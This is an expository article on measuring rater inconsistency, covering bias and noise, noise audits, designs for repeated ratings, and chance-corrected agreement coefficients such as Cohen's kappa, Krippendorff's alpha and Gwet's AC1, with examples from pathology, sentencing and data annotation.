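# Measuring inconsistency among raters: agreement within and between people, and what counts as noise

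## What it means for raters to be inconsistent

Rater inconsistency is variation in people's judgments of the same thing. Two people who judge the same case often give different answers, and one person who judges it twice may do so too. This happens when pathologists classify biopsies, judges set prison terms, and workers label text and images to train AI systems. Researchers in medicine, law, psychology and computing measure these differences with much the same statistics, mainly to find out how far they can trust a single judgment.

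Joann Elmore, a medical researcher, once had a skin biopsy that received three independent diagnoses, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. That experience led to *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017), for which Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues asked 187 American pathologists to read 48 biopsy slides each. They sorted the diagnoses into five classes, from harmless moles to the more advanced melanomas. Pathologists in the same group read the same glass slides, and any two of them put a slide in the same class 55% of the time. For one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 different diagnostic terms, although many of the terms in use called for the same treatment.

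At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read their slides again without knowing they had seen them before. They gave a slide the same class as before 67% of the time. In 31 of the 5,112 repeat readings, a pathologist moved a slide from the lowest class to the highest or the reverse. Elmore and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so these are not the rates of ordinary practice. The lowest class made up 10% of their biopsies, compared with 83% at a large health plan.

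### Raters, items and occasions

A rater is a person or AI model that judges, and an item is the thing judged, such as a slide, a court case, a sentence of text, or a pair of answers to compare. An annotator is a rater who labels data for AI systems. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three language models each labelled the same items three times. A model's three labels were identical for 81% to 89% of items, depending on the model.

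An occasion is one particular time at which a rater judges an item. Intra-rater consistency is how far one rater gives the same judgment of the same item on different occasions; inter-rater agreement is how far different raters give the same judgment of the same item. Other fields have their own names for the pair. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, use "repeatability" for the first and "reproducibility" for the second. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, a national survey of US federal judges, write of "intrajudge" and "interjudge" disparity, and they made up some figures to show the difference. Three judges sentence an identical case on three occasions, and the entries are years in prison:

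| | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occasion | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Second occasion | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Third occasion | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Mean | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Each column shows how consistent one judge is, and each row shows how well the three agree. Judge Y gives the same sentence every time but never agrees with the other two. Judges X and Z agree on the third occasion, but neither ever repeats a sentence, so a researcher who visited only that day would mistake a coincidence for a shared view.

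The two quantities also overlap, because part of the difference between two raters may be inconsistency that each would show when rating the same item again. Ulery and colleagues retested 72 fingerprint examiners after about seven months. On pairs of prints from different sources, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as they disagreed with another examiner's, so much of the apparent disagreement between examiners was inconsistency within each one.

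Researchers also have to decide what counts as "the same item". Elmore and colleagues could put the same glass slide under the microscope twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators saw some pairs of responses a second time with the order reversed. Treating these as the same item assumes that order should make no difference. Clancy and colleagues count a judge as unstable if the sentence changes between cases that are identical "or extremely similar", which requires deciding how similar the cases must be.

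### Bias and noise

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, popularized two terms for error. Bias is the average error of a set of judgments, measured against a correct value. Noise is variation among judgments that ought to be identical. The arithmetic below does not settle whether they ought to be.

Suppose several raters estimate a quantity that has a true value. Each estimate has an error *e*, which is positive if the estimate is too high. The bias *b* is the average of the errors. Each error is the bias plus a remainder, *e* = *b* + *d*, and the remainders average zero. The usual measure of noise is the standard deviation of the estimates, which is the square root of the average of *d*².

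Squaring one error gives *e*² = *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Now average over all the raters. The first term is the same for everyone and stays *b*². The middle term vanishes, since *d* averages zero. The last term becomes the square of the noise. The average of the squared errors, known as the mean squared error, is therefore

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Take two raters who overshoot by 1 and by 7. The bias is 4. The remainders are −3 and +3, so the noise is 3. The squared errors are 1 and 49, with an average of 25, and 25 = 16 + 9. (The averages here divide by the number of judgments, two. Software that estimates the spread of a wider population from a sample usually divides by one less, which would give 18 in place of 9 and break the identity.)

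In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial" but also extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias. If the two raters both settled on +4, the noise would disappear and the mean squared error would fall from 25 to 16. Kahneman says in the same interview that reducing noise "improves accuracy", but this assumes that the bias stays the same. If the more accurate rater deferred to the other and both settled on +7, the noise would again be zero, but the mean squared error would rise to 49.

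In practice, noise is much easier to measure than bias because you don't need to know the right answer. Suppose the two estimates were 51 and 57. Their average is 54 and each lies 3 away from it, so the noise is 3. If the truth is 50, the errors are +1 and +7, as above. If the truth is 60, the errors are −9 and −3, the bias is −6 and the mean squared error is 45, but the noise is still 3. Changing the true value shifts every error by the same amount, so the spread stays the same. Bias is the difference between the average judgment and the truth, so you can't compute it without knowing the truth. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare judgments to shots at a target. Someone who could see the holes but not the bull's-eye could measure how widely the shots scatter, but couldn't tell whether the whole cluster was off to one side.

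An organization can measure inconsistency without knowing the correct answer by running a "noise audit". It gives the same realistic case to employees who are supposed to be interchangeable, collects their answers separately and looks at how much they differ. Nesterak's interview describes an insurance company where executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the audit found about 55%. The audit compared the underwriters only with each other, so it would have missed an error they all shared, such as charging a third too little.

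### Level, stable pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* also popularized dividing the spread by source. Level noise is variation in raters' average severity, as when one judge gives longer sentences on average than another. Stable pattern noise consists of lasting differences in how raters respond to particular items, beyond their average severity. For example, a judge who is lenient overall may be consistently hard on fraud. Occasion noise is variation in one rater's judgments of the same item at different times, caused by fatigue, mood or anything else irrelevant to the case. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman gives the example of sentences varying with the outside temperature.

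*Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) applies these categories to radiation oncologists, who outline tumors on scans before treatment. One doctor may always draw larger outlines than another (level noise), doctors may respond differently to particular types of tumor (stable pattern noise), and any doctor may draw differently when tired or rushed (occasion noise). Like the book, the paper treats occasion noise as part of a broader "pattern noise", so the word "stable" is needed when only the lasting part is meant.

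In the table of invented sentences, the variation within Judge X's sentences and within Judge Z's is occasion noise. Judge Y's extra two years over Judge X's average are harder to classify. Y may be harsher in general or only in this kind of case, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

The statistics are older than the labels. Clancy and colleagues gave federal judges sixteen hypothetical cases and analyzed the answers of 208 of them using analysis of variance, a standard way to divide variation among its sources. Differences in the judges' average severity accounted for 21% of the variation in prison terms. Another 22.8% came from judges weighing particular features of a case differently, above all the type of offense. These correspond at least roughly to what were called level noise and stable pattern noise in 2021. Clancy and colleagues did not estimate occasion noise because they set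 instability over time aside, and they warned that their results probably understated the disparity for that reason. Simple Justice's *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021) quotes a newspaper article in which the book's authors use the study as an example. Psychologists had a more general tool in generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s to divide the error in a score among raters, occasions and other sources.

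Not everyone accepts the book's labels. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses "bias" for everything that stays with a rater and "noise" only for what changes from one judgment to the next. The variances are the same under either set of labels, but a judge's lasting severity is noise in the book's terms and bias in Arbuzov's, and whether either label fits is disputed.

### From difference to noise

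An agreement coefficient measures how far judgments differ. Calling the difference noise assumes that the judgments should have been the same, which the coefficient can neither support nor refute. Much of the difficulty in interpreting studies of raters comes from this assumption.

Kahneman and Sibony define noise as "unwanted variability", so calling variability noise implies that it is unwanted. Kahneman told Nesterak that they mainly have in mind an organization that wants to speak with one voice, and added that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. In McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony uses the example of medical diagnosis. If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. The claim that variability is unwanted is hard to dispute in this case because it rests on a fact about the patient.

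Sentencing is a harder case because there is no true sentence to look up. *Noise* concedes that the error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, where a true value is much harder to define. The spread of sentences can still be computed, but it is not clearly a spread of errors. Clancy and colleagues asked the judges what each sentence was meant to achieve, and a majority named the same goal in only three of the sixteen cases. In half of the cases, the goal made a significant difference to the prison term, with judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets giving longer terms than those who wanted to rehabilitate. Two such judges may disagree about what prison is for without either having made a mistake. The defendant can fairly object that the sentence depended on which judge happened to be sitting, but that objection appeals to equal treatment and would stand even if both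 sentences were defensible.

Low agreement among annotators may point to an ambiguous task, several valid interpretations or inconsistent behavior by the annotators, according to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). Differences that arise because more than one reading of an item is defensible are called human label variation. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning, on a chance-corrected coefficient where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. General carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap, since it would presumably have lowered agreement on both. But meaning could be harder to judge correctly, or it could leave more room for legitimate difference, and a coefficient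 of 0.33 is compatible with either explanation.

Raters who are said to judge the same item may have seen different things. Sibony attributes about three-quarters of a typical performance rating to noise, a figure that includes each manager's idiosyncratic response to the employee. But two managers may have watched the same employee do different work, in which case some of the difference between their ratings is information about the employee.

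When a rater contradicts an earlier judgment, the change is often noise, but *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes a possible exception. An expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment does in the story, then did it again months later. The reader cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The two sets of labels followed much the same sequence but started one step apart. A change that orderly could be a revised interpretation, though one reader and three myths are thin evidence.

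Agreement is also different from correctness. Reliability is the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences among items, and validity is the degree to which the ratings measure what they are meant to measure. Ratings can be reliable without being valid. For example, Ulery and colleagues retested examiners on 226 comparisons in which the examiners had wrongly ruled out a matching fingerprint. The examiners repeated the mistake in 68 of them, and each repeat counts as a consistent judgment.

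## Designing a study that can detect inconsistency

The table of invented sentences covered only one case, too few to classify Judge Y's severity. If each judge had sentenced that case only once, occasion noise would have been undetectable too. Researchers therefore need to decide who rates what, and how many times, before they collect any judgments.

### What each design can identify

Suppose raters score items on a numerical scale. Each score is the sum of four parts:

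score = item + rater + rater-by-item + occasion

The item part is the same for every rater. Level noise is variation in the rater part, stable pattern noise in the rater-by-item part, and occasion noise in the occasion part. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model for data labelling, with an extra term for how difficult or ambiguous an item is. In that model, the rater-by-item part can be an annotator's own defensible reading of the item, so it isn't necessarily error.

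| Design | What it can identify | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per item | Only the overall spread of scores | Differences among items and every kind of inconsistency |
| Several raters judge every item once | Level noise | Stable pattern noise and occasion noise |
| One rater judges every item twice | That rater's occasion noise | The rater's lasting tendencies and differences among items |
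| Several raters all judge all items twice | Level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise | None of the three |

Repeated ratings help distinguish lasting differences between raters from occasion noise. For example, Judge A gives six years for a fraud and four for a robbery, while Judge B gives four for the fraud and six for the robbery. Both average five years, so they don't differ in level. Judge A may always be hard on fraud, or both judges may vary from day to day. If both give the same sentences a month later, lasting differences become the likelier explanation. If each judge's two sentences are reversed, the first result was probably occasion noise. Two cases are far too few to be sure either way. In the equation, subtracting a rater's second score for an item from the first cancels everything except the occasion parts.

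Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, had no such repeats. They used 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders, with two to nine reviewers scoring each application. They measured how far each score was from the average for its application and tried to explain why some scores were further away than others. After they accounted for reviewers, applications, programs and funders, 55.2% of the variation in this distance remained. That remainder includes both a reviewer's lasting dislike of a particular proposal and the effect of a reviewer's bad morning.

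Stable differences among reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation, and Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that strictness and leniency explain little of the disagreement. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because their measure captures how far a score is from the average but not whether it is above or below. If every application had one reviewer who always scored a point above the average and one who always scored a point below, all the reviewers would be equally far from the average. Reviewers would then explain none of the variation in distance, even though level noise was large.

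Even with only ten raters and 100 items, having everyone judge every item twice takes 2,000 judgments. A study can reduce this number by repeating only a subset of the items, as long as several raters repeat the same ones.

### Choosing the items and raters

A random sample of ordinary work shows how often raters usually disagree, but most of the items may be easy. Difficult items produce more disagreement to study, but they make raters look less consistent than they usually are. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) took 50 items from each of four language datasets, choosing ones on which the original annotators had disagreed a lot. The study's annotators later changed about a quarter of their own labels, but that rate applies to contested items, just as the pathologists' results applied to difficult biopsies.

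A study can include extra hard items and still estimate consistency across all items, provided the researcher knows how common hard items are. Suppose 90% of items are easy, and raters repeat their own label on 98% of the easy items but only 70% of the hard ones. A random sample of 200 items would give a consistency of about 95% but include only about 20 hard items. A sample with 100 of each kind would include more hard items, but its overall consistency would be 84%. The researcher can correct this by weighting the two rates by how common each kind of item is (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70%), which gives 95.2%.

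How much the items differ from one another also matters. At the Foundation Dam, one of the four Norwegian funders, reviewers' scores differed from an application's mean score by an average of 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, the smallest difference of any funder. But a single review there also had the lowest reliability, at 0.18. The funder's scores covered the narrowest range, so even small differences between reviewers were large compared with the differences between applications. A study limited to borderline cases would have the same problem.

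Researchers also have to choose how large each item should be. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed a researcher who had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team could label each sentence or a whole exchange, and chose longer passages because they expected agreement to be higher. As a result, a remark repeated three times in one exchange counted only once, although repetition may well affect a jury.

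The raters should resemble the people whose judgments the study is meant to describe, and there should be enough of them that a few individuals don't determine the result. The Kavli Trust, another of the Norwegian funders, had only twelve reviewers, and they disagreed more than those at the other funders. When Hesselberg and colleagues excluded the trust, the share of variation attributed to differences between funders fell from 17.0% to 0.5%.

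How items are assigned to raters also matters. All four funders matched applications to reviewers' expertise, so a reviewer who seems harsh may have received weaker applications. Random assignment reduces this problem, and having every rater judge every item removes it.

### Collecting the judgments

Raters have to work independently, because discussion can hide the disagreement the study is meant to measure. A panel that reports one agreed score leaves no record of how far apart its members were. Agreement also tends to rise when people defer to a senior colleague or whoever spoke first, without the judgments getting any better.

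A second round of estimates is also a poor test of occasion noise if the protocol includes discussion, because experts may change their estimates after hearing a good argument. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* used such a protocol to compare seven experts' estimates, over two rounds, of the disease risks facing birds released into the wild. Disagreement rose for nine of the 20 quantities, fell for seven and stayed the same for four.

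The order of the items can create false patterns. If everyone sees the same items last, tiredness will make those items look difficult. If the second round uses the same order, people may repeat their tired answers and look consistent. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked bilingual annotators to label hate speech in two rounds. They gave two groups the items in different orders and also shuffled the answer options.

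In the second round, raters should not see their earlier answers. Ideally they also shouldn't know which items are repeats, and mixing in new items helps to disguise them. The task has to stay the same. In a dataset that Chew and colleagues analyze, four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, under blinded conditions, they judged the pooled labels and reasons rather than labeling the sentence pairs again. This tested whether they still found their own answers acceptable, which is an easier test than answering afresh because someone might accept an old label as reasonable but choose a different one if starting again.

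Attention checks are items with known answers that researchers use to catch raters who aren't reading. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowdworkers to rate how positive or negative 3,207 words and phrases were. The researchers had rated 5% of the terms themselves, and they threw out all the work of anyone who scored below 70% on those terms. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran put four clear-cut examples into each round and applied a stricter rule, keeping only the annotators who got every one right (22 of the 28 who finished).

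Checks like these can remove some of the inconsistency that a study is supposed to measure. They can also remove attentive raters who see things differently if the check items are a matter of opinion, which is at least partly true of how positive a word sounds. Researchers can guard against this by using only obvious cases as checks and calculating the results with and without the excluded raters. In the hate speech study, the two sets of results were similar.

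### The noise audit

The noise audit is a version of these designs for organizations. *The Uncertainty Project's Noise Audit* describes the procedure, based on an appendix to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book. The organization puts together a team of experts in the judgment under study, a project manager, and a senior sponsor accountable for the quality of the judgments. The experts write a set of cases that resemble real work. This step matters most because nobody will trust the results if the cases aren't credible.

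Before anyone judges a case, the team shows the materials to the organization's leaders, asks for objections and gets a commitment to accept the results. It can also ask the leaders how much disagreement they expect between two employees, and how much they would consider acceptable. *How noisy is your company*, in *strategy+business*, describes a survey of 828 senior executives in which the median expected variation in expert judgments was about 10%. Recording the leaders' forecast makes it harder for them to claim afterwards that they knew the result all along. Asking what is acceptable is useful because noise means unwanted variability, so someone has to decide how much is unwanted, and it's easier to do that fairly before seeing the numbers.

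The employees then judge all the cases at the same time, perhaps over half a day, without contacting each other. The organizers call it a "decision making study" and promise not to share individual answers. People who knew the study was about disagreement would presumably try to guess their colleagues' answers. After the last case, the employees fill in a questionnaire about which facts mattered most to them. This helps explain the differences, because an underwriter who overlooked a paragraph and one who read it but gave it little weight may quote the same price.

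A half-day audit in which each person judges each case once can measure level noise, but it can't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise, which the Uncertainty Project lists among the components an audit can reveal. To separate the two, the organization would have to bring people back for a second session, or at least include disguised repeats of some cases.

Researchers have used the method for other kinds of judgment. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* examined the labels in two tests of common sense for AI systems. The noise changed the estimated performance of both ChatGPT and humans, often by statistically significant margins. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) audited ratings of published research and found that gender and global affiliation had little effect on them, whereas differences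 between judges had a large effect. It concluded that "the problem is noise, not bias," but testing for particular biases doesn't rule out others that all the judges share.

### How long to wait before asking again

If the second round of rating comes too soon, raters may remember and repeat their answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If it comes much later, they may have learned something or changed their minds. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues that people's understanding of a concept changes as they label data, and it would be odd to call all of that change noise.

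Few studies in language processing repeat any items, and some of those that do don't report the interval clearly. In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research in computational linguistics, for papers that measured whether annotators agreed with themselves. They found 56 among more than 80,000 papers, and over half of these were about machine translation. Many papers in the archive involve no annotation, so the fraction makes the neglect look worse than it is, but 56 is still a small number. Fifteen of the 56 didn't give enough information to work out the interval. Most of the others repeated the items in the same session, so their results may partly measure memory.

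Measuring whether raters agree with their own earlier ratings still seemed to be rare in late 2025. Very few of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed then had done it, and one said of checking your own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Harvey and colleagues also found no agreed rule for how long to wait before rating the same items again.

Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks in their own experiment, as Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran had done. Both papers cite two earlier studies in support. In one of those studies, Kiritchenko and Mohammad showed workers 180 terms a second time, a few minutes to a few days later. Workers changed 37% of their ratings, and changed them more often after longer gaps. This is a good reason not to repeat items in the same session, but the study ended too soon to show what happens after two weeks.

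The other study did look at two weeks. Li, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, had annotators link the words of Chinese sentences to their English translations and then repeat the work. They scored the match between the two versions on a scale where 100% means identical links:

| Interval | Match with earlier links |
|---|---|
| One week | 98.15% |
| Two weeks | 97.07% |
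| One month | 94.51% |

The match fell by 1.08 points between the first and second weeks, and by another 2.56 points by the end of the month. That's about one point a week, with no sign of levelling off at two weeks.

The best evidence that a two-week gap is long enough comes from the hate speech study, where annotators returned after two to eight weeks and those who returned later were no less consistent. But each annotator returned only once, so the comparison between shorter and longer gaps is also a comparison between different people. Their agreement with themselves ranged from 20% to 92%, and among 22 people a spread that wide could easily hide a decline like the one Li and colleagues found. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran themselves say only that two weeks "may be sufficient".

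Forgetting and changing one's mind both lower consistency as the wait between rounds grows, so researchers can't tell them apart with only two rounds, but a third helps. Suppose raters judge the same items in January, March and May, by which time they have forgotten their earlier answers. If their answers only fluctuate at random, those from January should match those from May about as well as those from March. If their views are drifting, the January and May answers should match least. Researchers should also check whether the whole group has moved in one direction. Abercrombie and colleagues give the example of the #MeToo movement, which may have changed what many people find offensive.

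For crowdworkers labelling short texts, two weeks between rounds is a reasonable minimum, though nobody has shown that it's enough. More memorable items probably need longer, and the studies of fingerprint examiners and pathologists used gaps of at least about seven months. More raters tend to drop out over longer gaps, and those who stay may be unusually careful. Even with a two-week gap, only 16 of the 30 annotators who started the experiment in *Consistency is Key* completed both rounds of all four tasks. If raters can return several times, a study could assign each rater's items at random to different intervals, such as two, four and eight weeks. Comparing short and long intervals within each rater would keep differences between people from obscuring the effect of time.

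## Measuring agreement on categories

Many judgments assign an item to a category, such as hateful or not hateful, or one of the pathologists' five classes. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, it is the share of pairs of raters whose labels match. If three people label an item "yes", "yes" and "no", one of the three pairs matches, so agreement on that item is one third.

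Percent agreement is easy to understand, but raters can score well on it without looking at the items. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, imagine two raters who each say "yes" to 90% of items, independently of each other. Both say "yes" to 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "no" to 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82%. If each said "yes" to only half the items, they would agree on 50%.

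### Correcting for chance

Most agreement coefficients adjust for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A negative result means that the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

The coefficients differ mainly in how they define expected agreement. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that the word "chance" can obscure where this number comes from. Researchers can't observe it separately, so they have to derive it from a model of how people might assign labels at random. To see how much the model matters, take two sets of 100 items:

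| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "yes" | 40 | 75 |
| Only Rater A says "yes" | 10 | 10 |
| Only Rater B says "yes" | 10 | 10 |
| Both raters say "no" | 40 | 5 |

The raters agree on 80 items in each set.

Cohen's kappa, introduced by the psychologist Jacob Cohen in 1960, measures agreement between two raters. Expected agreement is the agreement they would reach by chance if each assigned labels at random but kept to their own overall rates. If one rater says "yes" to a share *a* of the items and the other to a share *b*, expected agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). In the balanced set, each rater says "yes" to half the items, so expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the skewed set, each rater says "yes" to 85% of the items, so expected agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22.

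Scott's pi, from 1955, uses a single rate for both raters, *p*, which is the average of *a* and *b*. Expected agreement is then *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Pi equals kappa in both sets because the two raters say "yes" equally often.

Fleiss' kappa works for any number of raters, as long as every item has the same number of ratings. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Suppose three raters label ten items "yes" or "no". They all say "yes" to four items and "no" to three, and they split two to one on the other three. Agreement is 1 on the seven unanimous items and one third on the three split items, for an average of 0.80. If 17 of the 30 labels are "yes", expected agreement is (17/30)² + (13/30)² = 0.509, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.59.

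Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For unordered categories, expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all the labels in the study differ. The second label is drawn from those that remain after the first, because a label can't form a pair with itself. This makes expected disagreement slightly higher than in Fleiss' kappa. In the ten-item example it rises from 0.491 to 0.508, and alpha is 0.61. The difference between the two coefficients shrinks toward zero as the number of ratings grows.

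In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), the statistician Kilem Gwet argues instead that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and that they guess on only some of the items. A guess between two labels matches the other rater's label half the time. The rate of guessing can't be observed, so Gwet approximates it by 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals 1 when the labels split evenly, as they would if everyone were guessing, and 0 when all the labels are the same. Multiplying by one half gives an expected agreement of 2*p*(1 − *p*). Gwet's coefficient, AC1, is 0.60 for the balanced set, the same as kappa. For the skewed set, expected agreement is only 0.255 and AC1 is 0.73.

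Some researchers use a fixed baseline instead, assuming that every category is equally likely. The resulting coefficient has several names, including Bennett's S, the G-index and, for two categories, PABAK.

| Coefficient | Model of chance | Expected agreement with *q* categories |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater labels at random, at their own rates | For each category, multiply the two raters' rates; add the results |
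| Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa | All raters label at random, at the pooled rates | Square each category's pooled rate; add the results |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for Scott's pi, but without putting the first label back | Slightly lower than for Scott's pi |
| Gwet's AC1 | Raters guess on some items | Add *p*(1 − *p*) over the categories; divide by *q* − 1 |
| Bennett's S | Every category is equally likely | 1/*q* |

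### Prevalence and rater bias

Kappa is much lower in the skewed set even though the raters agree just as often. The difference comes from prevalence, the share of items that belong to a category. When most items are "yes", two raters will often both say "yes" by chance, so expected agreement is high and the raters can't exceed it by much. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect in 1990, and many researchers now call it the kappa paradox.

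In an extreme example from Gwet, two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. They agree that 118 have it and disagree about the other seven. Percent agreement is 94.4% and AC1 is 0.94, but kappa is −0.02, which Gwet considers very hard to justify.

Similar results appear in current work on AI. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked an automated system's output and judged most of it correct. In some samples one annotator used only the more common label, and kappa was 0.000. Kappa is always zero when only one rater gives every item the same label. If that rater says "yes" to everything, the raters agree exactly as often as the other says "yes", which is also the expected agreement. If both raters say "yes" to everything, the kappa formula gives zero divided by zero. As *ragR* (2026) notes, kappa is then undefined, while AC1 still has a value.

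Feinstein and Cicchetti also described an effect of rater bias, which here means that two raters use a label at different rates, whatever the correct answers are. Suppose all 20 disagreements in the skewed set go the same way, so Rater A says "yes" to 95 items and Rater B to 75. The raters still agree on 80 items, but expected agreement is now 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725, and kappa rises from 0.22 to 0.27. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves the general result that, for the same observed agreement, kappa is lower for raters with similar rates than for raters with different ones.

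This is a problem for anyone studying noise, because Cohen's kappa can rise when two raters differ more in how readily they say "yes", and a lasting difference of that kind is the counterpart of level noise for categories. Scott's pi, alpha and AC1 don't have this problem because they depend only on the pooled rate, which is still 85%. Alpha is 0.22 in this example, close to Scott's pi, while Cohen's kappa is 0.27. Alpha and Cohen's kappa are therefore not equivalent for two annotators who label everything, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures for language data, describes them that way.

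### The case for kappa and the case for AC1

Vach and Gerke think a low kappa is often the right answer. If two raters each say "yes" to 90 of 100 items, each says "no" to only ten, so they can disagree on at most 20 items and their agreement can't fall below 80%. At 80% agreement, kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. For raters who ignore the items and say "yes" 90% of the time, kappa is 0 and AC1 is 0.78.

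In Gwet's own example, one rater said that two people lacked the trait, and the other said that five different people did. These ratings give no sign that the raters can find the people without the trait, but they can still be used to predict that a second rater would give the same label 94.4% of the time. Much of the argument over the paradox comes from using one number for both purposes.

Vach and Gerke also object to the formula for AC1, which subtracts 2*p*(1 − *p*) for agreement by chance. If two raters each assign one of two labels at random with probability *p*, this is the probability that they disagree. As the labels become more lopsided, chance agreement becomes more likely, but AC1 subtracts less for it. Vach and Gerke call this counterintuitive.

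Gwet's main evidence for AC1 is a simulation in which 95% of the people have the trait and each rater guesses 5% of the time. Kappa averaged 32% to 39% below the true reliability, depending on the number of people, while AC1 was within 1% of it. Vach and Gerke reply that this "true" value comes from the same model as AC1, so it's no surprise that AC1 is closer. In that model, raters either know the answer or toss a fair coin. But a rater who is unsure about a rare category may well pick the common label instead, and AC1 would then count some chance matches as real agreement.

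The choice of coefficient can change how strong agreement appears. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models locate things in videos, used AC1 to measure agreement between two people who checked the quality of its labels. For surgery videos, they agreed 83% of the time and AC1 was 0.782. If they were choosing between two labels, these figures imply that Scott's pi was only about 0.1 to 0.3. *AnyGroundBench* describes its AC1 values as "substantial to near-perfect agreement", using a verbal scale designed for kappa. Vach and Gerke and a recent methods review, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, both say that this scale should not be used for AC1.

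### Why kappa does not measure noise

Suppose that every item has a true label, "yes" or "no", and that two raters each record the wrong one 10% of the time, independently of each other. Their slip rate is 10% for every item. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree on 82% of items however many are truly "yes". For 1,000 items, the expected results are:

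| | Half the items are truly "yes" | A tenth are truly "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "yes" | 410 | 90 |
| The raters disagree | 180 | 180 |
| Both raters say "no" | 410 | 730 |
| Percent agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The raters are equally careful in both cases, but kappa falls by 0.25. Someone who saw only the two kappas would probably conclude that the second task was harder or the raters sloppier. AC1 doesn't solve the problem because it rises instead.

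Some algebra shows where the difference comes from. Count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If a share *p* of a rater's labels are "yes", the variance of those labels is *p*(1 − *p*). When half the items are truly "yes", the rater says "yes" half the time, so the variance is 0.25. When a tenth are, the rater says "yes" 18% of the time (nine tenths of the true cases plus a tenth of the others), and the variance is 0.148. The slips contribute 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in both cases. In this example kappa is the share that is left over:

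1 − 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.64

1 − 0.09 / 0.148 = 0.39

So kappa measures reliability, not noise. Here it changed because the items became more alike, while the noise stayed the same. The same thing happened at the Norwegian funder whose reviewers' scores were closest together but least reliable.

Reliability is still worth knowing, and anyone who plans to use the "yes" items has good reason to worry about the lower kappa. When a tenth of the 1,000 items are truly "yes", each rater correctly labels 90 items "yes" and wrongly labels another 90 "yes", so half of the "yes" labels are false, compared with a tenth when half the items are truly "yes". *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* points out that in medical studies, random mistakes in classifying patients weaken the apparent link between, say, an exposure and a disease. Under certain conditions, kappa indicates how much weaker the link will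 look.

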